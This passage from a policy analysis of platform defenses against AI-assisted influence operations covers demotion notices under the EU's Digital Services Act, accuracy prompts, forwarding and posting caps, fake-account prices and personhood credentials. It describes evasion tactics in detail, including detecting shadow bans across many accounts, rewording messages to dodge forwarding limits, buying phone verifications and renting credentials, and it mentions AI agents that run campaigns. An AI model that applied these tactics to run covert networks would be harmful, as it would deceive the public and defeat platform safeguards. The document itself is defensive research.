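An operator can try to regain lost reach with fake comments like the Israeli network's. In the scoring example, if fake activity doubled the engagement the system predicts from the stranger, the score would rise to 0.56, and the penalty would return it to its original 0.28.

Using fake comments to restore a demoted post's reach is worthwhile only if it takes few enough of them. A fake comment uses as much of an account's daily activity as a post does, and costs about as much to write. If every post needs m fake comments, the operator needs 1 + m times as many accounts and as much text, and K rises by the same factor. A tenfold demotion also multiplies K by ten, so the comments are worthwhile only if fewer than nine per post restore all the lost reach. If demotion halves reach, the operator can at best break even, and only if one comment per post restores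 it all. The extra accounts also create the links between accounts that investigators look for.

Comments from real people are cheaper than fake ones. In its August 2026 report, Meta describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated engagement bait, posts designed to provoke a reaction, to find targets for gift-card fraud. A political page could use similar bait to raise its standing before posting anything political.

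Operators can also find out that a platform has demoted them. According to WIRED, Mark Sargent, who makes flat-earth videos, noticed his views plunge when YouTube introduced its new system. The Zurich researchers could count which of their Reddit accounts were under a shadow ban. Leerssen mentions public tools, such as Shadowban.eu, that checked whether Twitter had delisted an account from search.

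A partial demotion is harder to notice because views go up and down anyway. Someone with one account that normally gets 100 views a day will quickly notice a drop to 10, but might mistake a drop to 75 for an ordinary bad week. An operator with 200 accounts can detect the smaller drop by averaging views across them, or by publishing the same post from a fresh account and one that may have been demoted, then comparing the results. Agents can run these tests and check the results every day without being asked. A platform could lower reach gradually or demote accounts at random times, but a penalty mild enough to escape a 200-account test would hardly hurt the operation. Keeping demotions secret therefore works better against ordinary users than against the organized operators it is meant for.

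### The duty to give reasons

Sex workers, LGBT+ users and climate activists have all complained of shadow bans, and in 2018 Donald Trump accused platforms, without evidence, of using them against conservatives. Some of these people were probably just getting less attention than usual, but they had no way to tell, which is the main objection to demotion. A demoted user may conclude that nobody cares what she has to say, instead of protesting as she could if her account had been removed.

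Leerssen adds that platforms turned to demotion for borderline material, which often breaks no law, so the most doubtful cases are handled least transparently. He is skeptical of the claim that secrecy is necessary to catch bad actors, because outsiders can't test it and secrecy also spares the companies bad press.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses the objection by requiring the platform to tell the author. According to the text that Prighter reproduces, this duty applies at the latest from the date the restriction begins, regardless of why or how the platform imposed it. A platform may delay a demotion to confuse an operator, but it can't demote a post first and explain later. Software can write the notice. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) lists what it must contain: the type of restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule that the author broke, the ways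 to appeal and, where relevant, any use of automation.

There are three exceptions:

- The platform has no electronic contact details for the author.
- It acted on an order from a public authority, in which case a separate article governs what the author learns.
- The material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means advertising spam.

The third exception would seem to fit bot networks, but it covers only commercial content, and Husovec notes that war propaganda usually isn't commercial, even when it is deceptive and high-volume. Leerssen thinks lawmakers considered political activity too sensitive for secret penalties. The exception might cover a hired firm that advertises for a client, though neither author discusses this. Platforms owe fake accounts arguing about Ukraine the same explanation as real people, and they owe it to new accounts too.

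In the example above, a notice on day three would move the operator from the last row of the table to the first. The operator would spend $10.60 instead of $1.60 and get back all 3,000 views, so demotion with notice is about as weak as removal against disposable accounts.

On Husovec's reading, platforms can demote some content without sending individual notices, because Article 17 covers restrictions on "specific items of information". A platform that imports a blacklist of websites into its ranking system must give reasons to everyone whose posts the list affects. If it downranks violent content in general, it only has to describe the practice publicly in general terms. By that reasoning, a platform could give less weight to comments from week-old accounts, which would reduce the effect of fake engagement without alerting individual operators. The act's recitals, in the text published by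 the Council of the EU, suggest a similar approach. They say the largest platforms should consider how bots and fake accounts spread material, and correct their recommendation criteria where necessary.

Leerssen worries about the same gap and thinks platforms may move their most controversial choices to parts of the ranking system that the law doesn't count as moderation. Husovec expects disputes over what counts, and a definition too generous to platforms would bring back the secrecy that Article 17 was supposed to end.

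Lawmakers could also narrow the duty. Leerssen points to an earlier EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses, which lets a platform withhold its reasons from a business that has repeatedly broken the rules. He also suggests separating notice of a penalty from the explanation and the appeal, and considering less protection for new accounts. The last of these would work best against disposable accounts, but every honest newcomer would lose the same right. Telling people only that they have been demoted would do little for secrecy, because that is all an operator needs to know to switch accounts.

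Actual notices may already be vague. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA*, an April 2025 complaint by the German civil rights organization Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argued that users often cannot tell why Facebook suspended their account or objected to their post. A vague notice still warns the operator but gives the honest user nothing to dispute.

In the EU, then, a platform gains little by demoting an account it is sure belongs to a covert network, and might as well remove it with the rest of the network. Demotion makes more sense for accounts the platform is unsure about, because a notice gives a real owner the chance to respond. It also makes more sense for websites and Pages that have built up an audience, because an operator can't replace them for a dollar.

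## Friction on posting, following and sharing

A platform has to decide which accounts or communities to act against before it can remove, quarantine or demote anything. Friction on posting and sharing can apply to everyone, so the platform doesn't need to identify an operator first. An operator who faces the same delay as everyone else also learns nothing about what the platform suspects.

Platforms can add friction with prompts, which ask people to think before they carry on, or with limits, which block or slow activity. For example, a platform can cap how many groups people can forward a message to, or slow a post that is spreading unusually fast. Researchers have tested prompts on millions of real users, but most of the evidence on limits comes from models.

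### Accuracy prompts

The best-studied prompt reminds people to think about whether news is true before they share it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments that their own group had run, with 26,863 participants. Participants rated how willing they would be to share true and false headlines, and some first saw a prompt, such as a request to judge the accuracy of an unrelated headline. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one, a fall of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines, which the paper calls "sharing discernment", grew by 72%, but this percentage is large because the gap was only about 0.05 without a prompt.

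*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) reports an independent attempt to replicate one of the group's earlier experiments, on headlines about Covid-19. The first 701 participants showed no significant effect. After the researchers recruited another 882, the combined sample showed a small one.

While these experiments measured what people said they would share, *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) measured actual sharing. Meta's researchers randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either ordinary ads or, in a few of the same slots, reminders about accuracy. Only 6.5% of the users had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. Among them, the reminder reduced the chance of sharing misinformation in the next hour by 2.6%. The estimates imply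 a fall from about 2.19% to 2.14%, or one fewer sharer for every 1,750 or so people who got the ad. Over the full three weeks, in which users got about three reminders each, the researchers detected no effect.

The team's academic members ran a similar trial with 75,763 Twitter users, who got about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the chance of doing so again fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. Repetition seems to help. Ads are also a weak way to deliver a reminder because people can scroll past them, so a prompt attached to the share button might work better.

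Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several prompts in a randomized experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. One made people click again to confirm that they wanted to share. Others warned them about misinformation in general, offered a fact-check, or asked them to consider the content carefully. The general warning worked best, reducing the sharing of false news while increasing the sharing of true news. The researchers estimated that all the prompts worked partly by making people think about their reputation. The operator of a fake account has no reputation to protect, except where it affects the account's reach.

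Accuracy prompts are also a poor match for much of what influence operations post. Lin and colleagues note that a prompt reduces sharing only when people already believe the content is inaccurate. Memes and opinions may contain nothing for them to doubt. Researchers also do not know whether prompts work on the few people who share the most misinformation, because they cannot tell whether such people take part in the surveys, according to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, a review by the same research group.

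### Twitter's prompts in 2020

In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first, and Facebook added a similar prompt in 2021. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of such measures, reports Twitter's finding that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. The figure doesn't show whether they also shared fewer bad articles.

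The company went further on October 20, two weeks before the presidential election. Anyone who pressed the retweet button now got a box for adding a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". People could still leave the box empty and retweet as before. According to Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020), retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two together fell by 20%. These percentages are consistent only if people had been posting about 15 retweets for every quote tweet. For every 100 retweets before the change, there were therefore 23 fewer afterwards and fewer than two extra quote tweets, so quote tweets replaced only a small share of the lost retweets.

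Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, studied more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of the average outlet fell by more than 15% after the prompt was introduced. Outlets with a poor record for accuracy lost no more than the others, and perhaps a little less. Liberal outlets lost about 20% and conservative ones only 5%, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. The same pattern held for college football teams, whose tweets lost fewer retweets if the college was in a mostly Republican county. Ershov and Morales also concluded that bots did not explain the difference between outlets.

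Twitter withdrew the prompt on December 16. It had hoped for more thoughtful sharing, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment* reports that many users hadn't realized they could still retweet normally. Some of the 20% fall may therefore have come from confusion, which would have worn off as people learned how the box worked.

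A warning aimed at particular posts had a larger effect. During the same election, Twitter labeled tweets it considered misleading and showed a notice to people about to share them. The Independent reported the company's estimate that quote tweets of labeled posts fell by 29%, partly because of the notice. But this measure loses the main advantage of friction, because someone first has to find and label the posts.

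### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The messaging app WhatsApp can't label or demote messages in the same way because it encrypts them and can't read them. After false rumors spread on the app in India and Brazil, it cut the number of people or groups a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the change in a model. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, recorded what circulated around each country's election, and linked any two groups that had a member in common. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. They then simulated a message spreading through these networks like an infection. Each member of a group that received it had some chance of forwarding it, up to the limit.

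Lower forwarding limits slowed the message about tenfold, and by up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256, but they usually didn't stop a highly contagious message from eventually reaching nearly everyone. Suppose, for simplicity, that every group has 100 members, no two groups overlap, and one member in 200 forwards the message to as many groups as the app allows. With a limit of 20, each forwarder reaches 2,000 people, of whom 10 forward it in turn. With a limit of five, each forwarder produces only 2.5 more, so the message still grows but takes 13 rounds instead of five to reach 100,000 new forwards in a round. If the message is less contagious and only one member in 1,000 forwards it, each forwarder produces two more with a limit of 20 but an average of half of one with a limit of five, so the lower limit makes the message die out.

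Delay is useful when a message goes stale quickly, and about 80% of the images that de Freitas Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared within two days. But in a version of the model that used real timings from India, where people and programs repost quickly, a message reached 60% of users in the first 200 minutes even with the forwarding limit of five. In Indonesia, a message took more than two weeks to reach 80%. The model covers only public groups, and the researchers think messages pass from these into private ones.

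An operator can get around a forwarding limit more easily than an ordinary user can. The limit counts only forwards, so a program can avoid it by sending the same claim to each group as a new message, worded differently each time. The limit then applies only to the real people who forward those messages.

### Feeds without reshares

In the most drastic test of friction on sharing, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. The experiment, run with Meta and reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not affect beliefs or opinions*, randomly assigned consenting users to this feed or an ordinary one. People without reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. By the end, they also knew less about the news,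 but their political attitudes and polarization didn't change significantly.

The experiment covered individuals rather than the whole platform, so everyone else kept sharing, and their beliefs could still reach the participants in other ways. It also didn't look at influence operations separately. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that less sharing means less persuasion. Removing every reshare is a much stronger measure than a prompt, and it somewhat reduced participants' knowledge of current events without measurably changing their opinions.

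### Several modest measures together

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modeled how friction would combine with other responses. They used 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 election. In their model, the expected number of posts in the next five minutes is:

exp(α + β·v)

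α is the ordinary level of discussion, β measures how strongly attention produces posts, and v is the attention the story is getting. v rises with the number of followers of the people who have just posted and fades with time. The researchers fitted the model to each burst and then ran it again with different policies.

| Simulated policy | Reduction in posts about the false stories |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
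| Remove everything on the story after four hours | 55.6% |
| "Circuit breaker" that cuts v by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompt that reduces sharing by 5% | 15.2% |
| Prompt that reduces sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Prompt that reduces sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

A circuit breaker slows a trending topic without deleting it, for example by no longer recommending posts about it. The modest combination applied one to only 5% of content, after two hours, and removed a fifth of that content two hours later. It also included a 10% prompt, kept existing bans in place, and banned verified and very large accounts after three false stories.

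Small measures have large effects in this model because each post prevented would have led to others. The circuit breaker's figure needs careful interpretation because v is in an exponent. If β·v were 5, cutting v by 10% would reduce the next five minutes' posts by 39%, since e to the power −0.5 is about 0.61. To apply a "10% circuit breaker", a platform would have to find out how much recommendation to switch off to cut v by 10%, and it might be a lot.

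The 10% reduction assumed for prompts is also optimistic. It matches the survey experiments, but Facebook's reminders achieved a reduction of 2.6% for an hour, and only among people who had recently shared misinformation. Twitter's quote-first rule reduced sharing by about 20%, though for accurate and inaccurate outlets alike. The rule was in force for much of the period the data cover, so the model's baseline already includes some friction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures they simulated may already have been in place, and that nobody has tested the results on a real platform.

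The package's three-strikes rule depends on the same account returning for a third story, so an operator with disposable accounts can abandon each one after two. Its circuit breaker acts on a topic, so switching to new accounts doesn't evade it, but agents could push many small stories, none of which spreads fast enough to trigger it.

### Flooding, deception and infiltration

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, built a model that includes the operator's accounts. It contains about 10,000 simulated people, connected in the way a sample of real Twitter users were in 2017, and about 500 fake accounts. At each step an account either posts something new or reshares one of the 15 latest items in its feed. People favor items that are appealing, recent and popular among those they follow. The fake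 accounts post only worthless material, and they can use three tactics:

- Infiltration gets real people to follow the fake accounts.
- Deception makes worthless posts irresistibly appealing.
- Flooding posts the same item up to 64 times, so that it looks popular.

The researchers measured the average quality of what real people saw as a percentage of the quality in a network without fake accounts. Infiltration did the most damage, reducing quality to less than half when each person had a 10% chance of following each fake account. Flooding at full strength, with a 1% chance of following, reduced it to just under 70%, and full deception had about the same effect. All three together at full strength reduced it to 30%.

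The ranking depends partly on how strongly the researchers applied each tactic. If each person has a 10% chance of following each of 500 fake accounts, the average person follows 50 of them alongside about 180 real accounts. More than a fifth of the accounts in that person's feed would then be fake, which is far beyond anything Meta has reported. At a 1% chance, the person follows five. It is still reasonable to conclude that followers matter more to an operator than posting volume, since someone has to see a post before its appeal or apparent popularity can help.

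Truong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that operators did less damage when they targeted people with many followers. The worthless posts collected in a few feeds, where they competed with one another, and the rest of the network was unaffected.

The model gives platforms a reason to add friction to following as well as posting. Operators often gain followers by following strangers, some of whom follow back. Suppose 5% follow back, each follower has a 5% chance of seeing any given post, and strangers add another five views per post. An account that can follow 500 people a day gains 25 followers a day and averages 375 over a 30-day life, which gives it about 24 views per post. If a cap allows only 50 follows a day, the account averages about 38 followers and seven views per post. At the earlier prices and 20 posts a day, a million views cost about $390 with the cap and $110 without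 it. Few ordinary people would notice a cap of 50 follows a day, except perhaps in their first week.

Truong and colleagues recommend warning people when they follow an account that posts low-quality material, and asking accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human. They also cite evidence that flooding makes accuracy reminders less effective.

### Simulations with language-model agents

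The simulated people in these models follow simple rules, and researchers have begun to replace them with language models that read a feed and decide what to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 simulation of this kind in which encouraging people to comment did not significantly reduce the spread of misinformation. Public accuracy labels and blocking particular influencers did, especially in networks where a few accounts have most of the connections. *IO Factory* (2026) also simulates the operators. Its AI agents run a campaign through public accounts under a hidden manager, and the researchers compare the results with a matched run. Schroeder and colleagues favor such simulations for testing detectors because defenders can't see how a real swarm makes decisions.

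Simulations of friction are useful only if the simulated people behave realistically. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) finds that when language models simulate who believes and shares misinformation, they give too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to their social networks, compared with humans. This is a serious flaw for testing forwarding limits, which work through the network. The simulated people may also respond to a friction prompt more sensibly than tired people on a phone would, because the models are trained to follow instructions.

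*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a more careful method, checking the simulated effect of an intervention against a field experiment with humans. In each of 20 rounds, its agents browse a feed of 40 posts and can like, comment, repost or follow. The interventions change how much news appears in the feed and where, so the paper has no results for prompts or caps. But the quote-first rule and the accuracy ads would be good tests for simulations of friction, because researchers already know how real people responded to them.

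### Ten posts a day

Suppose a platform shows a five-second prompt before every post, and an operator wants to publish 10,000 posts. A person posting by hand would spend about 14 hours looking at prompts, but a program with many accounts can wait out the prompts at the same time, so the delay has practically no effect on the operator.

Prompts still affect the real people who spread an operation's posts. On Twitter in 2016, 75–80% of exposures to Russian accounts came from retweets by ordinary users. A rule that cut this sharing by 20% would have reduced the operation's reach by about 15%, and somewhat more if people were retweeting one another's retweets. In the cost formula, a 15% fall in v raises the price of a million views from $533 to about $630, roughly what the mildest measured demotion achieved. Among conservative users, who cut their sharing by only about 5%, reach would have fallen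 by around 4%.

If the platform replaces the prompt with a cap of 10 posts a day per account, the operator needs 1,000 account-days to publish 10,000 posts. These can come from many accounts at once or from a few over a longer period. The table shows how many accounts the operator needs, with and without quick removal.

| Time allowed for 10,000 posts | Accounts needed if none are removed | Accounts needed if each lasts three days |
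|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 days | 100 | 334 |
| 30 days | 34 | 334 |
| 100 days | 10 | 334 |

The text costs $10 in every case. At $1 an account, the accounts cost between $10 and $1,000, or ten times that if only one in ten works, as IntelEye found. The cap therefore seriously hinders someone who needs 10,000 posts by tomorrow, but hardly affects someone who can wait three months unless the platform also removes accounts quickly. It also doesn't affect accounts that post about once a day, as those in the Zurich experiment did.

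A posting cap would have hindered the Internet Research Agency more than it would an agent-run operation. Ludmila Savchuk's quota there was 165 to 215 posts and comments a shift. If each account had been limited to 10 posts and comments a day in total, she would have needed 17 to 22 accounts and would have had to remember what each persona had said. Software can keep track of 1,000 personas as easily as 20, so a cap limits an automated operation only to the extent that accounts are hard to open.

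### What friction costs honest users

Accuracy prompts seem to burden ordinary users very little. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* tested them in a more realistic imitation of a social media feed and found that they improved the quality of the news people shared without reducing likes or the sharing of non-news posts. In *Good news or bad news?*, a study of high-school students, a prompt warning that positive stories are more likely to be false slightly reduced the sharing of true ones too. If a prompt appeared before every post, people would probably stop noticing it, and it would then delay them for no benefit.

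Ershov and Morales found that Twitter's quote-first rule reduced traffic from Twitter to news outlets' own websites, with a larger drop for liberal outlets. A rule that treats everyone alike can still favor one side if the two sides respond differently, which is awkward for a platform a few weeks before an election.

Limits on sharing do the most harm when news is urgent. Frightened people forward both flood warnings and false rumors about kidnappers to everyone they know, and a cap on forwarding slows both. A two-hour circuit breaker has the same problem, since an eyewitness video and a fabricated one can look alike until somebody checks. Platforms could exempt emergency services and established news organizations, but the first report often comes from someone else.

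Posting limits are also likely to affect activists. Someone organizing a strike may well post 40 times in a day from her only account, and a daily cap of 10 would stop her by mid-morning, while an operator could spread the same number of posts across four accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts, which makes them hard to tell from coordinated AI accounts. Any limit that reacts to sudden activity will catch both.

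Operators could use a circuit breaker against activists. If a platform slows any post that spreads too fast, someone with 1,000 fake accounts can share a protester's video until the breaker trips. To prevent this, the platform could count only shares from accounts with a long, independent history, or have a person review the post before slowing it. Human review takes time, and in the simulation the benefit of intervening shrank quickly as the hours passed.

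## Friction on opening accounts

A cap on posts or follows applies to each account, so an operator can get around it by opening more accounts. Platforms can respond by making accounts harder or more expensive to open, or by limiting how many one person can have.

### The Sybil problem

Reddit ranks posts partly by votes, and readers look at likes and follower numbers when they judge how popular an opinion is. These numbers are treated as counts of people, so anyone who controls many accounts can distort them. Computer security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

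If 300 people vote on a post, 100 for and 200 against, an operator with 101 fake accounts can reverse the result. At the price of 2 cents per upvote reported in Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), this would cost about $2. The article estimates that 40 cents' worth of votes can lift a planted post into the range that AI chatbots quote.

Automated influence operations also happen outside social media. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, *Personhood credentials*, 2024). Each comment or vote in such an attack can look ordinary, so the defenses concentrate on who can get an account.

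### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a person can solve and a program supposedly can't, such as reading distorted letters. Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems could already solve them. Even before that, bots could pass the puzzles to human workers, who solved them for a fraction of a cent each. At half a cent per puzzle, solving one for each of 1,000 accounts would cost $5.

In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts tested account sign-up on social media platforms for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). They built a program that opened accounts automatically, using commercial email and phone-verification services. It could register on TikTok and YouTube without encountering a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually required one, which a paid service could solve.

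Facebook and Bluesky stopped the program by detecting its accounts and suspending them immediately after it created them, rather than with a puzzle. The researchers also failed to automate sign-up on the Russian network VKontakte, which only lets people register through its phone app. Automating that would have required AI that can operate a phone.

### The price of a phone number

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and pass the codes to paying customers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index tracks what they charge for codes from more than 500 sites and apps. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the study based on the index, appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

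The price of verifying an account by phone depends heavily on the number's country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. The global average by platform was about $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Jerusalem Post reported that Jon Roozenbeek, the study's senior author, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

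A cheap verification may not work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as business lines, and many platforms block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards look like ordinary users' numbers, but a seller needs banks of phones to use them.

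These prices are part of c, the cost of an account in the cost formula. The table uses the earlier values for the model-run operation (20 posts a day, five real views per post and a cost of a tenth of a cent per post), with phone verification as the only account cost.

| Where the phone number comes from | Price per account | A million views if accounts last 30 days | A million views if they last 3 days |
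|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $227 | $467 |
| United States | $0.26 | $287 | $1,067 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,843 | $16,633 |

An operator would pay eight times as much per view with Japanese phone numbers as with Russian ones, but only about a quarter more with American ones. If only 21% of the American verifications work and the seller doesn't refund the failures, each working account costs about $1.24, close to the $1 assumed in earlier examples.

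The price of a Japanese phone number protects Japanese users only if the operator needs one. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about another country's elections, and most readers won't notice where it was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number.

That difference probably explains how account prices change before elections. The Cambridge team studied eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspect demand from influence operations, but they can't see who the buyers are, and scammers or domestic campaigns may also be busier at election time. The increase is a useful warning sign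 but hardly an obstacle, since it adds only about 15 cents to the $1.02 price of a WhatsApp account.

Governments can raise the price of account verifications. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, the first in Europe, and the index should show whether British verifications become more expensive. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

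### Buying fake engagement

Many customers never open an account, because they can buy likes and comments from someone who already has thousands of accounts. NATO StratCom COE has tested this market since 2019. In its first experiment, described in *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*, it bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers for €300. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the purchased engagement was still online.

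In 2025 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement for 126 of their own nonpolitical posts. They report spending €252 on 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 accounts. The €252 figure may be a mistake, because they also give the same amount as the total for a separate test with advertisements. Either way, each fake like or comment cost very little.

They checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four. The account prices in the table are averages from three markets that sell ready-made accounts.

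| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% (83% elsewhere in the same report) |

On average, platforms removed 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. If every account ran the same risk of removal each day, each platform's removal rate would imply an average account life of roughly 11 days on VKontakte, 20 on X, 71 on Facebook and 141 on Instagram. The 30 days assumed in the earlier examples is therefore too long for VKontakte, plausible for X and probably too short for Facebook and Instagram.

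VKontakte closed nearly all the accounts, but most of the likes and comments they had delivered stayed. A platform that wants accurate counts also has to subtract the engagement from the accounts it closes.

In the advertising test, the researchers spent €130 on ads run from fake accounts they had bought and got 206,234 views, or about €630 per million. This is close to the $533 in the model-run example. The ads were nonpolitical, and views from a chosen group of voters would surely cost more. Still, if a platform makes ordinary fake accounts much more expensive to use, operators can buy ads instead, so the platform needs to check advertisers at least as carefully as ordinary users. The researchers easily bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, but left VKontakte out of this test because it requires advertisers to go through a government identity check.

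### The Notre Dame test

In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues examined what happens after sign-up. They opened accounts by hand on eight platforms, then used a program that controlled a web browser to log in and publish a post generated by an OpenAI model.

The program eventually posted on all eight platforms. X, Reddit, Mastodon and LinkedIn did nothing to stop it. TikTok showed several CAPTCHAs, which the researchers mostly avoided by waiting an hour or two between logins. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before allowing the fourth, and Threads, which requires an Instagram account, asked the fourth for a phone number. The team checked the posts until the end of July 2024 and found that no platform had removed or flagged them.

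Radivojevic and colleagues' conclusion that every platform failed to detect the bots is too harsh on Meta, because an operator who loses three accounts for every one that works pays four times as much for each working account. The researchers suspect that frequent logins exposed the accounts, and a patient operator could log in less often.

The test was also easy for the bots to pass. For ethical reasons, they didn't interact with anyone, and most published only the word "test", so platforms had few reasons to act against them. The experiment shows that automated posting is possible, but provides little evidence about whether hundreds of accounts could argue about politics for a month. People opened the accounts, so the experiment didn't test automated sign-up, which the NATO center's program and the agents in The New York Times report later managed.

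### Fees, devices and documents

A sign-up fee adds directly to c. In October 2023, X began a trial called "Not a Bot" in New Zealand and the Philippines. New users had to verify a phone number and pay $1 a year before they could post, like or reply. X had published no results when Radivojevic and colleagues wrote about it almost a year later.

Suppose an account costs 10 cents and a platform adds a $1 fee. The price of a million views rises from $233 to $567 if accounts last 30 days, and from $533 to $3,867 if they last three. An honest user pays $1 a year, while an operator who loses an account every three days pays about $122 a year in fees to keep one running. A fee therefore works best on a platform that already finds fake accounts quickly, but it does little against an operation with a government's budget.

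Platforms can also check the device. Reddit, for example, accepts passkeys, which are login keys that a phone or computer stores and unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A passkey shows that somebody unlocked a device, but the same person can own several devices and use each one many times. If a $100 phone can open 100 accounts before the platform blocks it, the phone adds $1 to the cost of each account.

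Identity documents are harder to get in bulk, but a platform usually sees only a picture of one. Adler and colleagues note that AI can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driver's license, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people with their passports. Some sellers offer accounts that have already passed the check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that sells TikTok accounts advertised as verified under a real name. An identity check also gives the platform far more information than it needs to establish that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have an account.

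### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood answers just that question. Adler and colleagues propose a "personhood credential", which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. It relies on two things that AI can't do: turn up somewhere in person, and break modern cryptography. The credential could work like this:

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she exists and hasn't had a credential before. It could use an existing document, a scan of her iris, or people who vouch for her.
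2. Her phone creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public one to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid keys. The issuer records that she has received a credential, but not which key is hers.
3. When she opens an account on a website, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that she has a valid key but not which one.
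4. The phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from her private key and the site's name. The site stores it.

In symbols, the nullifier is

N = H(private key, site)

where H is a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. If she tries to open a second account on the same site, the phone produces the same N, and the site can refuse. Another site gets a different N. The two sites can't tell that the numbers belong to the same person, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer. The zero-knowledge proof has to cover N as well, or she could simply make one up.

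A site could allow more than one account per person. Including a counter from 1 to 3 in the calculation, for example, would let each person open three accounts with no visible connection between them. The site could also store the nullifier of anyone it bans, so that the person can't come back under a new name.

If each person could open only one account and bans were permanent, an operator would need another person's credential to replace each removed account. An operator running 1,000 accounts at a time, each lasting three days, needs 10,000 accounts over a month. Phone checks at 10 cents each would cost $1,000. Credentials from 10,000 people would cost $200,000 if each person rented one out for $20, an invented price.

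### Rented credentials and corrupt issuers

Renting out credentials is the most obvious way around the system. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if sites let each credential open unlimited accounts. A limit makes this harder, because someone who rents out her only account on a site can't use the site herself. But a person who has no interest in Reddit loses nothing by renting out her right to a Reddit account, and most people are not interested in most sites. Credentials that expire soon, or that require the holder to prove again that they are hers, would make renting and theft less convenient.

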